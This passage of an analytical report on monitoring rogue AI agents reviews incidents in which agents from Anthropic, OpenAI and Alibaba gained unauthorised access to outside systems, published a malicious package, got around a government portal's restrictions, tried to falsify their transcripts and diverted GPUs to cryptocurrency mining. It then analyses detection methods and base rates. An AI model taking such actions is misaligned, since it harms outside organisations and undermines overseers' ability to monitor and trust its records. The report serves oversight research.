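OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day.

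Anthropic had approved these tests, which asked Claude to break into fictional targets. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it available. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. But one model continued after recognising that its target was real, while another stopped when it reached the same conclusion.

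The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. PyPI, a public registry of Python software, did automatically remove a malicious package that Claude had published, but 15 real systems had already run it. The removal did not reveal that an AI agent had published the package, and it did not lead anyone to the test.

The Services Australia case took longer to come to light. In June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines for an internal evaluation got around access restrictions on a Medicare statistics portal. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that it reached both public and non-public files. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the access to 18 June and OpenAI's discovery of it to 11 August, 54 days later. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports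 that OpenAI waited another 30 days before telling the agency and attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* reports that OpenAI found the breach during a wider review, which it had started partly because of the Hugging Face attack. The portal had refused the agent some information before the agent got in, and a server can record such refusals. But public websites also refuse ordinary visitors, so a refusal alone would have been weak evidence of an intrusion.

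A search of old records works only if the records are accurate. The agents in the Hugging Face attack researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use. A second record that the agent cannot write to, such as a network log, would help show whether a transcript is accurate.

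### Mining on training servers

In the 2025 case, GPUs did work that nobody had approved. *Let It Flow* (2025), which introduced an agent model called ROME, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the research team's training servers. The agent had tried to reach internal network resources, and some of its traffic resembled cryptocurrency mining.

The team took the first alerts seriously but suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder. The violations returned at irregular times across several runs, so the researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records. The unusual traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had diverted some of the GPUs to mining without being instructed to.

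### Could a GPU monitor have found them?

| Case | Had someone approved the computing? | First signal of the incident | Who noticed | Earlier alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes, for a security test | Intrusion into the victim's systems | Hugging Face | OpenAI staff investigated two alerts but let testing continue or resume |
| Anthropic's tests | Yes, for security tests | Stored transcripts | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | PyPI removed a package, but nobody traced it to the test |
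| Services Australia | Yes, for an internal evaluation | Review of agent activity | OpenAI | None known |
| ROME | Yes for training, no for mining | Firewall alerts | The training team | The team first treated the alerts as an ordinary security incident |

In all but the ROME case, the unauthorised activity took place inside approved workloads. The models were running inference on machines their developers had assigned for testing them. A classifier that recognises training would have had nothing to flag, and a check against declared work would probably have found no discrepancy. This is an inference from the type of work, because the reports describe the agents' actions but not their GPUs' power or memory use.

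Mining is a better target for a GPU monitor. A classifier that detects training would not have flagged ROME's mining, but a check against declared work, like Kimpson's, might have. Kimpson's check reliably flagged programs unrelated to AI. However, his declared work did not include training, and mining could be harder to detect on a GPU that was also training a model.

The four cases can't show that network records are generally more useful than GPU monitoring. Companies already run firewalls and keep transcripts, so they find the incidents that leave traces there. An unapproved job that used spare GPUs and sent no unusual traffic might never appear in an incident report. None of the cases involved an escaped copy of a model running on machines it had obtained for itself.

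### Signs visible from outside

Bollinger and colleagues drew on their interviews and the literature to compile 12 signs of AI systems outside human control. They rated each sign on how feasible it is to observe and how much it would reveal. Only two rated high on both: publicly shared chatbot transcripts in which a system manipulates people or disobeys them, and work that is far too thorough or sophisticated for its purpose.

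Other signs on the list include leaked access keys in public code repositories, reports to AI incident databases, and plausible explanations that hide the true extent of what a system is doing. Continuous activity at a pace no human could match was rated lowest because it is easy to imitate. A growing amount of ordinary automation also fits that description. For example, an approved coding agent may submit changes for days without a break.

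Excessive thoroughness has a similar problem. OpenAI wants its models to keep working on difficult tasks and notes that finding shortcuts can be desirable, which makes it hard to draw the boundary between wanted and unwanted behaviour during training. Suppose 90% of rogue agents and 5% of legitimate ones do far more than their task requires. This sign would then have a likelihood ratio of 18, but if 1 agent in 10,000 is rogue, only about 1 in 560 agents showing it would be rogue.

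The recent incidents allow a rough check of the list. Claude's attempt to publish the malicious package fits the description of excessive effort. To open the account it needed, it looked for a phone number, tried to get money to pay for one, and finally found an email provider that did not require one. But this effort was visible only in Anthropic's transcripts. The practitioners' most trusted lead, traffic to companies that sell inference, would probably have revealed nothing about these tests because the developers were running their own models.

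Bollinger and colleagues had no confirmed incident to test their study on when they published it on 23 June 2026. The OpenAI agent had entered the Medicare portal five days earlier.

### Why these reports don't give a base rate

Anthropic's review comes closest to providing a base rate, with six runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. If the reference detector had screened all of those runs, it would probably have flagged the six along with about 1,410 legitimate ones, so only about 1 alarm in 240 would have been correct.

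The true rate in those runs could be higher, because the review may have missed some cases. If it found *k* rogue runs among *n* and its recall was *R*, the estimated base rate is

*k* / (*nR*)

If the review caught only half of the cases, the estimate would double to about 1 in 11,750. Anthropic does not report what share of cases the review caught, or how many runs it flagged and then cleared. The estimate is also uncertain because it rests on only six cases. If the runs were independent and the review missed nothing, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 11,000. Four of the six cases came from the same test scenario, so the real uncertainty is greater.

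The figure also comes from unusual conditions. Anthropic had instructed its models to attack something, without the safeguards it gives customers, and it counted only runs in which they could have reached the internet. Ordinary use may produce far fewer incidents per run. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in its products. Applying that factor to Anthropic's figure would give about 1 in 2.4 million, but the companies' models and tests differ too much to treat this as an estimate. It does show that someone who used a rate from a security test to plan customer monitoring could greatly overestimate how often incidents occur.

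The total number of agents in the Hugging Face case is known only roughly, as METR reports that OpenAI launched "tens of thousands" of them. If that means between 20,000 and 100,000, the 700 attackers were between 0.7% and 3.5% of the total. However, the attackers recruited and helped one another, so they count as one incident rather than 700 independent cases.

The tasks also made misconduct more likely. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. Agents with solvable tasks had much less reason to look for another way to pass. A company that removed the unsolved tasks could have a much lower rate of misconduct with the same models.

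The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look. The Hugging Face attack led two companies to search their records, and both found older cases. A rise in reports after July 2026 could therefore reflect more searching, more misconduct or both.

### Data that would permit an estimate

A developer would have to publish how many runs it reviewed, grouped by the type of work and the safeguards in place. It would also need a stable definition of a rogue run. Companies might disagree, for example, on whether to count an agent that breaks the rules by accessing the internet and reads a public page. METR has asked investigators to establish similar facts about each incident, including the models involved, the conditions and the active safeguards, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

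Reading a random sample of runs is the simplest way to find cases that detectors miss, but it takes a lot of work when cases are rare. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 run in 100,000 is rogue, reviewers would have to examine about 300,000 random runs and find no rogue ones. At 20 minutes per run, this would take 12,500 eight-hour shifts.

Checking only a sample of the runs that a detector did not flag takes less time but leaves the number of missed rogue runs uncertain. Suppose a detector had flagged 1,416 of Anthropic's runs, and reviewers then read 3,000 of the remaining 139,590 at random without finding a rogue one. Up to about 140 of the unflagged runs could still be rogue, far more than the six that Anthropic found. Planting known cases, as in the tests of declaration checks, would measure the review's recall with less work, provided the planted cases resembled real ones.

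Two separate searches of the same records could also help estimate the total number of rogue runs, including those that neither search found. If one search found six, the other found five, and three appeared in both, the estimated total would be 6 × 5 / 3, or ten. This method assumes that the searches miss cases independently, but two language models reading the same transcripts would probably overlook some of the same subtle cases, making the estimate too low.

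These methods need a complete record of runs, which a developer can keep for its own tests. For escaped copies on rented machines, the records are spread among cloud providers. Each provider would have to investigate a random sample of its customers' accounts before anyone could estimate a rate.
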